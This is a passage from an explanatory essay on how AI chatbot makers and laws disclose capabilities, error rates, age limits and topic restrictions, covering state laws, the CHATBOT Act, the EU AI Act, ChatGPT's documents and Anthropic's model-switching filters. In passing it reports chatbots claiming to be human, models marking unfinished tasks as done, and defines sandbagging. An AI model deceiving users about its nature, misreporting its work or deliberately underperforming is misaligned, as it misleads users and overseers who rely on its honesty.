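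Colorado operators will also report to the attorney general every year. The attorney general can request any further figures needed to judge whether safeguards work, according to the office's page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Those figures could be more informative than a count of referrals, if parents get to see them.

New York and Rhode Island were the only states in the September comparison without extra rules for minors. On October 28, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. From January 1, 2027, a chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions or an actual relationship with the child. The law also bans messages that use flattery or encourage secrecy, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*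 (2026). These bans regulate the product itself, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider might prefer.

### The federal CHATBOT Act

Congress has considered a bill that would require companies to tell parents more than most state laws do. Senators Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the *CHATBOT Act* in April 2026, and the Commerce Committee later sent it to the full Senate with unanimous support. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. Teenagers would need a parent's consent, and the parent could set up a family account for them too.

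The bill would let parents turn on a "transparency label", which would state only that the chatbot is an AI and that an AI generated its answers. A more useful provision would require the company, before a parent creates a family account, to explain in simple terms what each parental setting does.

One of those settings controls how long the chatbot can use what a child has told it. The company would have to offer several levels that balance protection against the chatbot's effectiveness. To explain these levels well, it would have to tell parents what the child loses at the strictest one. For example, a homework tutor might lose its record of which fractions the child struggled with last week. This would tell parents only a little about what the chatbot can do, but they would learn it while making a choice that depends on it.

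### Two articles of the EU AI Act

The EU has one rule on disclosing that a system is an AI and a much more detailed one on disclosing capabilities and limits, but the two rules protect different people. Article 50, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that users learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

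A provider can leave out the notice if, in the circumstances, it is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. California's general notice has a similar condition. Both make sense for someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet, but the people who most need a notice may not get one under a test based on a reasonable person. Mr. Wongbandue may have been one of them after his stroke, although his chatbot's claims to be human could have misled a reasonable person too. Someone with a similar impairment who is confused only by a chatbot's friendly manner would have a weaker claim to a notice.

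Article 13 deals with high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for scoring exams or ranking job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the official text. Such a system must come with instructions that state, among other things:

- its intended purpose;
- how accurate it is, by what measures, and what could make it less accurate;
- known or foreseeable risks, including risks from misuse that the provider could foresee;
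- where appropriate, how well it performs for the groups of people it is meant to be used on.

A similar list for a homework chatbot would answer many of a parent's questions. In it, the company might say that it built the chatbot for pupils aged 13 to 17, that the chatbot got 4% of school algebra problems wrong in tests, and that it often made up references for history essays.

But Article 13 requires this information for deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use a high-risk system in their work. If a school buys exam-scoring software, the school gets the accuracy figures, but Article 13 gives the pupil no right to see them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, the information should help deployers understand the system's strengths and limitations and meet their own legal obligations. This makes sense when a school or an employer decides how to use the system, but a person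 who asks a chatbot about eviction law has to decide alone whether to rely on the answer. A general chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 13 would not normally apply to it.

Article 13 will also start later than planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved its start to December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to August 2, 2028, for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Lawmakers cited delays in the technical standards companies need and in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market when the rules start are mostly exempt until their designs change significantly.

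Extending Article 13 to general chatbots would not be simple because, unlike exam-scoring software, they have no single purpose to test against. A law could instead require companies to disclose test results for the uses they advertise. A company that promotes its chatbot as a tutor, for example, would have to report how well it tutors.

### How few duties concern capabilities

The table sorts the main duties by what companies must disclose. It includes the CHATBOT Act, which is a bill, and Colorado's draft rules.

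| What the company must say | Where the duty comes from | Who is told | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | All twelve state laws, Article 50, CHATBOT Act | Users | Identity |
| Companion chatbots may not suit some minors | SB 243 | Users | Limits |
| What the crisis protocol is | SB 243 and some other state laws | The public | Safeguards |
| How often it referred users to crisis services | SB 243 | A state office, which posts data | Safeguards |
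| How it protects children | Adam's Law | The public | Safeguards |
| What an auditor found, in outline | Adam's Law | The public | Safeguards |
| That a parent may get an alert | Adam's Law | Children with linked accounts | Safeguards |
| That parental controls exist and how to use them | Adam's Law | Parents | Safeguards |
| What each parental setting does | CHATBOT Act | Parents | Safeguards, some capabilities |
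| Known limitations of software that helps make important decisions about people | Colorado draft rules | Businesses that use it | Limits |
| Purpose, accuracy, risks and performance by group | Article 13 | Businesses and public bodies | Capabilities and limits |

None of the duties in the table that are in force or due to start in 2027 requires a company to tell ordinary users what its chatbot does well or how often it is wrong. The bans on posing as a licensed professional and general consumer law against deception restrict false claims about capability, but a company can comply with both by saying nothing about what its chatbot can do.

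Neither California act specifically requires operators to tell users whether staff may read their conversations, although privacy laws may require them to disclose some information about this. The law only partly covers output steering. Adam's Law requires operators to label advertisements shown to children and forbids chatbots from presenting a purchase to a child as necessary to keep up the relationship. The FTC has proposed a broader statement on steering.

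The emphasis on safeguards makes sense because a parent whose child may be suicidal needs a working crisis protocol far more than the product's error rate in algebra. Regulators can also check identity notices easily and at low cost.

### Objections from both sides

Some critics think these laws interfere too much with product design. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* argues that the federal bill would require family accounts, time limits and labels on the assumption that one design fits every chatbot. This worry is reasonable for products that change every few months, but it applies less to the duty to explain settings, since a company can rewrite an explanation when the product changes.

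Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several categories in New York's law are broad or undefined. It is hard to say, for example, when encouraging a child who has finished an essay becomes prohibited flattery. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media nevertheless called the law the strongest of its kind in the country. His group's priority is to stop harmful behavior, and a notice about flattery would be a poor substitute.

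A company can give children different notices only if it knows which users are children, but the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation considers age verification ineffective. Adam's Law lets an operator avoid age checks by treating everyone as a child. Few general chatbots could do this in practice, because adults would be limited to two hours a day until the operator actually knew they were adults.

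Privacy advocates object most strongly to what the CHATBOT Act would let parents see. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), points out that a family account would give parents a full record of a teenager's conversations, along with tools for analyzing them. Hackers, litigants or an abusive relative might also get hold of that record. EFF adds that the bill would extend to 17-year-olds a parental-consent system written for children under 13, and would push companies to check everyone's age.

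The bill's sponsors reply that parents, not technology companies, should decide how children use chatbots, according to the U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The bill also says it does not require age verification, and a teenager's parent can consent without opening a family account. EFF answers that fear of liability will lead companies to verify ages anyway. This seems likely, because they could break the law by overlooking evidence that a user is a minor. EFF also calls the record of conversations "permanent", which goes further than the bill. The bill gives parents access to the conversations but does not say how long a company must keep them.

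The bill also requires clear explanations for parents but doesn't specifically require companies to tell teenagers that a parent can read every conversation. Adam's Law gives parents much less access, yet it requires a warning to the child that an alert is possible. Teenagers need to know that a parent can read their chats to make an informed choice about what to confide, though knowing this may also stop them from asking for help.

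Others think California's laws are too weak because companies still control most of what the public learns. Adam's Law brought back the independent audits that legislators had removed from SB 243, but kept the full reports confidential. The legislature says it did this to protect companies' proprietary information. That is a fair reason to withhold an audit report, which may describe internal controls in detail, but a much weaker reason to withhold the risk assessment's summary of test results. Operators already have to write that summary, and they could publish how often their chatbots encouraged self-harm in tests without revealing the test questions or how their filters work.

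## Company documents: advertising, terms of service and system cards compared

The law requires little disclosure about what AI products can do, so users mostly depend on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI's documents about ChatGPT give different impressions of how much to trust it, partly because the company writes them for different readers.

### From model cards to system cards

System cards descend from the model card, a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people could compare models by how well they work and for whom. Their example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down error rates by age and gender. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the standard headings, which include intended use, metrics, training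 data, and caveats and recommendations.

A user could learn a lot from a card with all of those headings filled in, but the same 2024 paper reports a concern that model cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out limitations and evaluation, which would help users. More detailed cards moderately increased downloads, so developers had something to gain from writing them.

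Unlike a smile detector, ChatGPT has no single task its maker can test it on, and OpenAI surrounds the model with filters and other safeguards. In 2023 the company published a system card with GPT-4, covering the model's dangerous abilities and the measures taken against them. It has published one with each major model since.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how far system cards have moved from their original form. It has about 50 pages on alignment and on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, but only about one page on hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. None of the first ten chapters is about intended use. This emphasis makes sense for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without step-by-step guidance, but it leaves little information for someone who wants to know how well ChatGPT handles tax forms.

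Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards at length, suggests another reason for their size. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a lot of the material has to be there "in case something goes wrong" and looks exactly as one would expect, so he skips it.

### Two transparency indexes

Researchers have scored companies on what they publish about their foundation models, the large general models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of this project. For the first edition, in 2023, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defined 100 indicators and compiled public information on ten companies. They gave each company a chance to contest its score before publishing it. In 2024, 14 companies submitted their own reports, and some disclosed facts they had not published before.

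The average score then fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Changes to the index may explain some of the fall, since it added new indicators in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time.

The first edition offers the clearest comparison between subjects that concern users and those that concern the inside of the model:

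| Subject | Average share of points in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 62% |
| Limitations | 60% |
| Usage policy | 44% |
| Feedback | 30% |
| Training data | 20% |
| Computing power | 17% |

Companies were more open about what their models could do than about how they had built them, which is roughly what a user would want. They did worse on feedback, which includes how people can report a problem. But a company could earn points for limitations by describing them in a technical paper, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that most users could find them. In 2025, companies were still secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. Parents have more reason to care about use and effects than about training data and computing power. If a company knows how many teenagers ask its chatbot about depression, it usually doesn't publish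 the number.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It documents each agent's legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. For 25 of the agents, the developers published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four agents had their own system card. Customers can't learn from the underlying model's card what happens once the agent has access to their email. The index doesn't measure whether ordinary users understand what companies publish.

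### ChatGPT's documents side by side

Looking closely at one product shows what the scores leave out. ChatGPT is a good case because OpenAI publishes more about it than many companies do about their chatbots. The table compares six documents on three questions. The launch post and system card are for GPT-6 Astra, the first model of OpenAI's current generation, which began in September 2026. The contract is OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individuals outside Europe, and the store listing is OpenAI's *ChatGPT* page in Apple's App Store. The help page, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, lists typical errors.

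| Document | How often is it wrong? | What should it not be used for? | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post (September 3, 2026) | "Hallucination rate" of 4.2%, briefly 2% | Promotes it for professional work, science and coding | — |
| App Store listing (June 2026) | No warning about errors | Promotes it for "tailored advice" and "instant answers" | Rated 13+ |
| In-chat notice (2025 wording) | "can make mistakes" | "Check important info" | — |
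| Help page | "not always right", with kinds of error | — | — |
| Terms of Use (January 1, 2026) | "may not always be accurate" | Professional advice; important decisions about a person | 13, with a parent's permission under 18 |
| System card (September 3, 2026) | Results on cases that users flagged | Reports how the model handles harmful requests | Stricter limits for users thought to be under 18 |

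Only the launch post gives a figure for errors where a casual reader might see it. The help page describes the kinds of error, and nothing in the chat window prompts users to connect the two.

In 2023, the notice under ChatGPT's message box warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" and gave the date of the version in use. By 2025, OpenAI had shortened it to a less specific line: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic and Google put very similar notices in Claude and Gemini. OpenAI still uses the phrase "people, places, or facts" in its terms, where far fewer users will see it.

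Such a notice costs almost nothing, reaches nearly everyone and never goes out of date. It never goes out of date because it would be true of any chatbot, whether it gets one answer in ten wrong or one in ten thousand. (Whether these notices change what people do is a question for experiments.)

### What the 4.2% means

OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in Astra's launch post twice in about a day. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune article, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post. At 2:23 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, it gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m., when most people could finally open the page, the rates were 2% and 9.4%. By the following evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures.

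Astra hallucinated about a third as often as its predecessor according to the original figures, and closer to a fifth as often according to the afternoon's figures. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and setup, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. This explanation is plausible, and some of the other changes that day favored Anthropic's models. But if a few points of variation are normal, readers shouldn't give much weight to the difference between 2% and 4.2%, and the post would have been more informative with a range.

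The size of the range should depend on the number of questions in the test. With 500 questions, a measured rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way from chance alone. With 5,000 questions, the margin is about 0.6 points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, found that OpenAI had left the number of questions out of the system card. They said the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation".

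A reader also needs to know whether the percentage counts answers or individual factual claims. If 4.2% of answers contain a false statement, a user who asks ten questions will probably see no false statements. If 4.2% of claims are false, and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has about a 35% chance of containing at least one error. A student writing a history essay would find the first product fairly dependable but would need to check the second line by line.

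OpenAI reports the hallucination results in the card under the heading "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". A test built from such cases is a reasonable way to check whether a new model has stopped making known errors, but a poor way to estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. Flagged conversations are probably harder than average, which would make the true error rate lower than the measured one. But users can only flag errors they notice, so the test leaves out errors such as invented references that nobody looks up.

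Relative claims are even harder to interpret. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it said GPT-5.6 Sol made factual errors 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Android Authority. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.2%, or from 1% to 0.32%. A user should still check most things that matter if the error rate is 3.2%, but perhaps only the most important ones if it is 0.32%.

### From a test score to a capability claim

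A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare models. Turning a benchmark score into a claim about a product takes several steps, and each one leaves out information a user might need.

1. The developer runs the model on the tasks with a particular *harness*, the set of tools and instructions around the model, and a particular level of reasoning effort.
2. It chooses which result to report. "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", OpenAI notes on the launch post.
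3. It puts the best scores at the top of the announcement and the conditions in footnotes.
4. It sums up the scores in a general claim about the model.
5. Journalists, advertisers and users apply the claim to the product.

Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how much the first two steps matter. According to Forlini, the foundation that created the benchmark measured 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Even 63% was well ahead of every other publicly available model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* post gives the score as 99% in its opening. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* described Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" in a sentence that mentioned no test or harness.

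Both numbers are true, and the higher one may be the better guide for a company that builds its own harness. Someone using the ChatGPT app can't choose the harness and can't tell which number is closer to the performance they are getting. In one case, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then told Fortune it might reverse the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

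The model a company publicizes is often not the one a user gets. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 6, 2026), OpenAI promised Plus and Pro subscribers more reliable facts. Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in the family. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* described this as restricting free users to the weakest model. OpenAI objected that Luna was still better than what free users had before. The Decoder accepted this but stood by its main point, that free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's best reasoning models.

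OpenAI began bringing GPT-6 to every tier of ChatGPT in October (Moon, 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*). A day earlier, it had published a separate system card with a section on hallucinations (OpenAI, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*). The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, came out on November 17 for paying and institutional users of the Codex coding tool and ChatGPT Work, a version of ChatGPT for longer projects (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Information exists for each model, but users have to know which model is answering them before they can look it up.

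High benchmark scores also don't measure much of what makes a product good or bad to use. GPT-6.2 had impressive benchmark results, but early testers complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, marked tasks as finished too soon, and gave confusing answers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

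System cards have the opposite bias to the launch post, which makes results look better by using maximum scores. OpenAI built its main safety tests from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns in the Astra card that the error rates do not represent average use. It also ran those tests without the product's outer safeguards, to see how the model behaves by itself. Both choices make the results look worse than what a typical user would see. The tests for users under 18 are closer to the real product, because OpenAI ran them with its teen protections switched on, but they also concentrate on difficult cases. Astra did better than its predecessor on all six subjects tested, including self-harm and eating disorders, but a parent can't learn from these results how often a 14-year-old will get a harmful answer.

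The card's one clear advantage over the launch post is its change log. On September 22, OpenAI recorded there that it had corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, after finding a mistake in the test's configuration. Anyone who had relied on the old results could see that they had changed and why. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that scores often shift just before a launch and that he would like companies to explain what changed whenever they revise them.

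### What the product is for, and what it is not for

The documents differ most on professional work. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Under the Terms of Use, individual subscribers agree not to rely on the same product's output as "a substitute for professional advice". The two can be reconciled, since a spreadsheet may meet an accountant's standards without being advice, and a professional who uses ChatGPT can check the result. But for a Plus subscriber who uses it because they can't afford an accountant, the launch post encourages a use that the terms prohibit.

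The terms also bar people from using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person. OpenAI's examples include decisions about credit, education, employment, housing, insurance and medical care. The rule is sensible for a landlord who wants ChatGPT to rank applicants, but read literally, it also covers a mother who asks whether her son's rash needs a doctor and then acts on the answer. OpenAI clearly expects such questions, since it tests its models on medical conversations and tells parents in its App Store listing that the app contains "Health or Wellness Topics". It also uses the listing to invite people to "talk through a tough situation".

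This is not always a contradiction, since talking through a problem is different from getting a diagnosis. But the listing does not make clear where OpenAI draws the line, and the terms draw it so broadly that nearly everyone presumably breaks them often. The terms therefore give users little guidance about which uses are dangerous.

OpenAI's terms of service offer the service "as is", and users accept that they rely on the output at their "sole risk". Where the law allows it, OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who has paid $19.99 a month for Plus all year could recover at most about $240, however costly the error. Buyers can't infer much about quality from these terms, because software companies routinely disclaim warranties for good and bad products alike, although under Grossman's theory of warranties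 buyers should take such an offer as a sign of poor quality.

These documents differ because they serve different purposes. Companies write launch posts to win customers, so they pick tasks at which the model excels. Lawyers write terms of service to limit the company's liability, so they have an incentive to make the warnings as broad as possible. Researchers write system cards to report tests under set conditions, such as hard cases with no filters, which make the results informative for them but unrepresentative of ordinary use. The documents can therefore conflict without anyone lying, although authorities have found some AI companies' capability claims deceptive.

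No company document seems intended to help users decide when to trust the product. The help page comes closest, but it covers only the kinds of errors the product can make.

### Age ratings and minimum ages

The documents conflict less on age, but a parent could easily misread them because they cover different things. An App Store rating describes an app's content. ChatGPT's 13+ rating means that a 13-year-old may infrequently come across material such as realistic violence, sexual content and drug references. According to the listing, some content may warrant a higher rating, and OpenAI manages access to it with controls inside the app.

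The minimum age in the terms determines who may enter into the contract. A user must be at least 13, or older where national law sets a higher age of consent. Anyone under 18 also needs permission from a parent or guardian, though the main terms do not require proof of it. The store's rating does not mention this permission, so a parent who lets a 15-year-old install apps rated 13+ may not realize that OpenAI expects them to have approved this one. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also tell teenagers to ask a parent to read the terms with them.

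In March 2025, OpenAI's app was rated 12+ in Apple's App Store, although the company's terms already set the minimum age at 13. The mismatch probably arose because Apple had no 13+ category until later that year. Still, the parent of a 12-year-old would have seen a rating that suggested the app was suitable for their child, even though OpenAI's terms did not allow the child to use it.

The system card describes how the model treats users who appear to be young. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users "known or predicted to be under 18", for instance on romantic role-play. When OpenAI doesn't know a user's age, it has to guess, so it may apply these limits to an adult or fail to apply them to a teenager.

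Minimum ages also differ between companies with similar products. Anthropic's is 18 and OpenAI's is 13, but this difference is a poor guide to which chatbot is safer for a 16-year-old. A company may set a high minimum because it has found risks to teenagers, or because it doesn't want to pay for building protections and parental controls for them.

### The case for short warnings

Companies have two respectable reasons to keep their warnings general. Detailed limits go out of date, and few people would read them.

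OpenAI's recent releases show how quickly a list of a product's weaknesses can go out of date. Between early August and mid-November 2026, the company updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra, added the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, brought GPT-6 to all tiers and then released GPT-6.2. A list printed in July would have been wrong in places by September. In its terms, OpenAI describes the field as "rapidly evolving" just before it warns about accuracy. An outdated list can also do harm, because users may keep checking things the product now does well or trust it on something that an update has made worse.

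Very few users will open a system card of more than 70 pages, and a longer notice in the chat window might only lead people to ignore it. This fits what Ben-Shahar and Schneider concluded about mandated disclosure in general.

Both arguments are stronger against a long list than against a short one. Some weaknesses have lasted through many releases. Chatbots were inventing references in 2023, and OpenAI still warns about this on its help page, so it could put that warning in the chat window without rewriting it every month. For facts that change quickly, OpenAI already runs the tests, publishes a system card with each release and logs corrections. It would still have to pick out the few results that matter to users and put them where people would see them, with the name of the model and the number of test questions.

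A company that did this alone would take a commercial risk, so none has much reason to go first. If OpenAI displayed an error rate of 4% while its competitors said only that their products "can make mistakes", some customers would probably conclude that ChatGPT was less reliable. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake when they judged undisclosed information too favorably.

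## What companies say about restricted topics

Companies restrict some subjects deliberately, and they could tell users about these restrictions more easily than about errors. OpenAI, for example, knows which subjects it has restricted but can't predict every false statement ChatGPT will make. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should handle restricted subjects. Both have also changed their models' answers on some subjects without telling users in the chat, and both had to explain the changes afterwards.

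### Where a restriction sits

A company can restrict a subject in several parts of a product, and each affects what the user sees.

| Where the restriction sits | How it works | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model to decline some requests or answer them cautiously | A refusal in the chatbot's own words, or a partial answer |
| Operator's instructions | The company that offers the chatbot writes a rule into the system prompt | A refusal or a change of subject, often without a reason |
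| Separate filter | A second program checks the question or the answer | A standard message, or an answer that breaks off |
| Age setting | The product applies stricter rules to accounts it treats as belonging to minors | A more cautious answer, which may not mention age |
| Switch to another model | The product sends the question to a model with different abilities or rules | A normal-looking answer, with or without a notice |

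Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If the chatbot refuses and says it doesn't discuss toxic gases, the user knows to read the bottles or call a poison line. If it says only "I can't help with that", the user still knows to look elsewhere but may wonder whether the service is broken. A partial answer might recommend gloves and an open window but leave out the dangerous combinations, so the user may think those precautions are enough. If the service switches to a weaker model without telling the user, it might give a confidently worded list that omits one dangerous combination.

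Refusals mislead users less than the other results do, although they annoy them more. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, many people were too trusting even when they could see that a sender had withheld something, and someone who gets a partial answer can't see that anything is missing.

### What the published rules promise

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models' behavior in a document called the Model Spec. It includes a "chain of command", which settles whose instructions the model should follow when those of OpenAI, outside developers and users conflict. The October 2025 version, since replaced, described the *Model Spec* (2025) as the company's main form of transparency. In it, OpenAI also committed to further transparency whenever it significantly changed the model's behavior in other ways, such as through system messages or because of local laws.

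OpenAI makes two other commitments about output steering. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. It also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity". This promise is strong, but it applies to only one row of the table and, read literally, doesn't cover a filter or a switch to another model.

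The promises are also weaker for products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI encourages these developers to follow the same transparency principles but does not require it. It says users can always get a transparent experience in its own products. That helps a pupil using a homework app only if the pupil knows the app runs on an OpenAI model and suspects that it is withholding something.

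OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) adds principles for users aged 13 to 17, which commit ChatGPT to being transparent with them and taking extra care on higher-risk topics. OpenAI sometimes has to predict a user's age, so openness about the age setting matters to adults too. A 30-year-old mistaken for a teenager may conclude that ChatGPT refuses to discuss a subject with anyone. If the refusal mentioned age, they would know there was a mistake to correct.

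In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to follow a business's restrictions whenever there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, even an unstated one. Its example is an airline that tells its customer-service chatbot not to discuss the weather. A new employee given that instruction would probably guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be giving authoritative advice about delays, even though out of context the instruction looks like withholding useful information.

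Whatever a business's instructions, Claude should by default be willing to tell users what it can't help with, "even if it can't say why, so they can seek assistance elsewhere". It should also refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. A business may limit what Claude does for its customers, but may not use Claude to deceive them or withhold information in ways that damage their interests.

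The airline's customers would learn about the restriction only if they brought up the weather. A traveler who asks for general advice on catching a connecting flight could get a helpful answer that doesn't mention the storm, and would have no reason to check a forecast.

*Claude's Constitution* also says that Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about not helping. The constitution rules out "sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do.

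Anthropic's constitution describes how the company intends Claude to behave, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always behave that way. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity, and may use some of them in training without publishing them widely. Users can therefore read about how Claude should refuse requests, but they can't learn everything it has been trained to refuse.

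### System prompts that anyone can read

Published system prompts show the wording of some restrictions. Anthropic's 2025 system prompt for Claude Opus 4 told the model not to explain its refusals, because explanations come across as "preachy and annoying". Users who wanted reasons had grounds for complaint, but the prompt also told Claude to state at the start of an answer which parts of a request it would not carry out.

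xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Grok had been bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. In July, during the scandal over Grok's antisemitic posts, outsiders could see on GitHub that xAI had deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated.

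Few users will look up a prompt on GitHub, but journalists and researchers do, and they can compare versions. Publishing a prompt is much less useful for learning about restrictions in training, filters or model switches, which the prompt may not mention. Outsiders also can't easily check that the published prompt is the one in use, and Anthropic, for one, doesn't publish every version.

### ChatGPT's switch to another model

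In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. OpenAI said it would do this whichever model the user had selected. Late that month, paying subscribers using GPT-4o, an older model that many of them preferred for its warmth, noticed that a different model sometimes answered their messages about emotional or personal matters while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

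Many paying users were angry that ChatGPT had switched them to a different model. They had paid partly for the choice of model, and some said that ordinary expressions of feeling were enough to trigger the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system". When a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with more care. He said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active when asked.

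OpenAI had a reasonable case for the switch itself. A model that people like for its warmth may be a poor choice for someone in danger, and the change supported the company's crisis protocol. A distressed person who saw a prominent notice could also feel that the company had flagged them and stop confiding.

The case for telling users only when they ask is weaker. Users had no reason to ask unless they suspected that the model had changed, and a chatbot can give false answers about itself. OpenAI had announced the policy in a blog post, but someone mid-conversation needed to know whether it applied to the answer on the screen. OpenAI could have shown this by putting the model's name in a small label below the answer, without commenting on the user's state of mind.

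### Blocked requests in Claude Fable

Anthropic labels Claude's answers when it blocks certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. So when Fable declines to design a molecule, the reason may be Anthropic's policy rather than the model's ability.

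Fable's filters check every request and send most blocked ones to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, lists the subjects:

| Subject | What Anthropic tells users | Who answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Fable can help with routine security tasks, but users should expect frequent switches | Claude Opus 4.8 |
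| Much of biology with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and drug design | Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research | Claude Opus 5 |
| A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models | The safeguards are intentionally broad | Claude Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Fable blocks these outright | Nobody |

When Anthropic's own apps switch a conversation to a weaker model, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and the conversation then pauses after a block.

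The notice is especially useful because the filters also check files, search results and Claude's memory, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything on the subject and would have little chance of guessing the cause. According to the help page, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything, including those its biology filter stops. In software that other companies build on Fable, switching is off unless the developer sets it up, so those users can't learn from Anthropic's page what they will see.

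Anthropic's figures on how often this happens are less helpful. When the first version launched in June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the average at less than 5% of sessions. An average over all users has the same weakness as the average error rate in the worked example. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology teacher would have run into the filter constantly and an accountant almost never.

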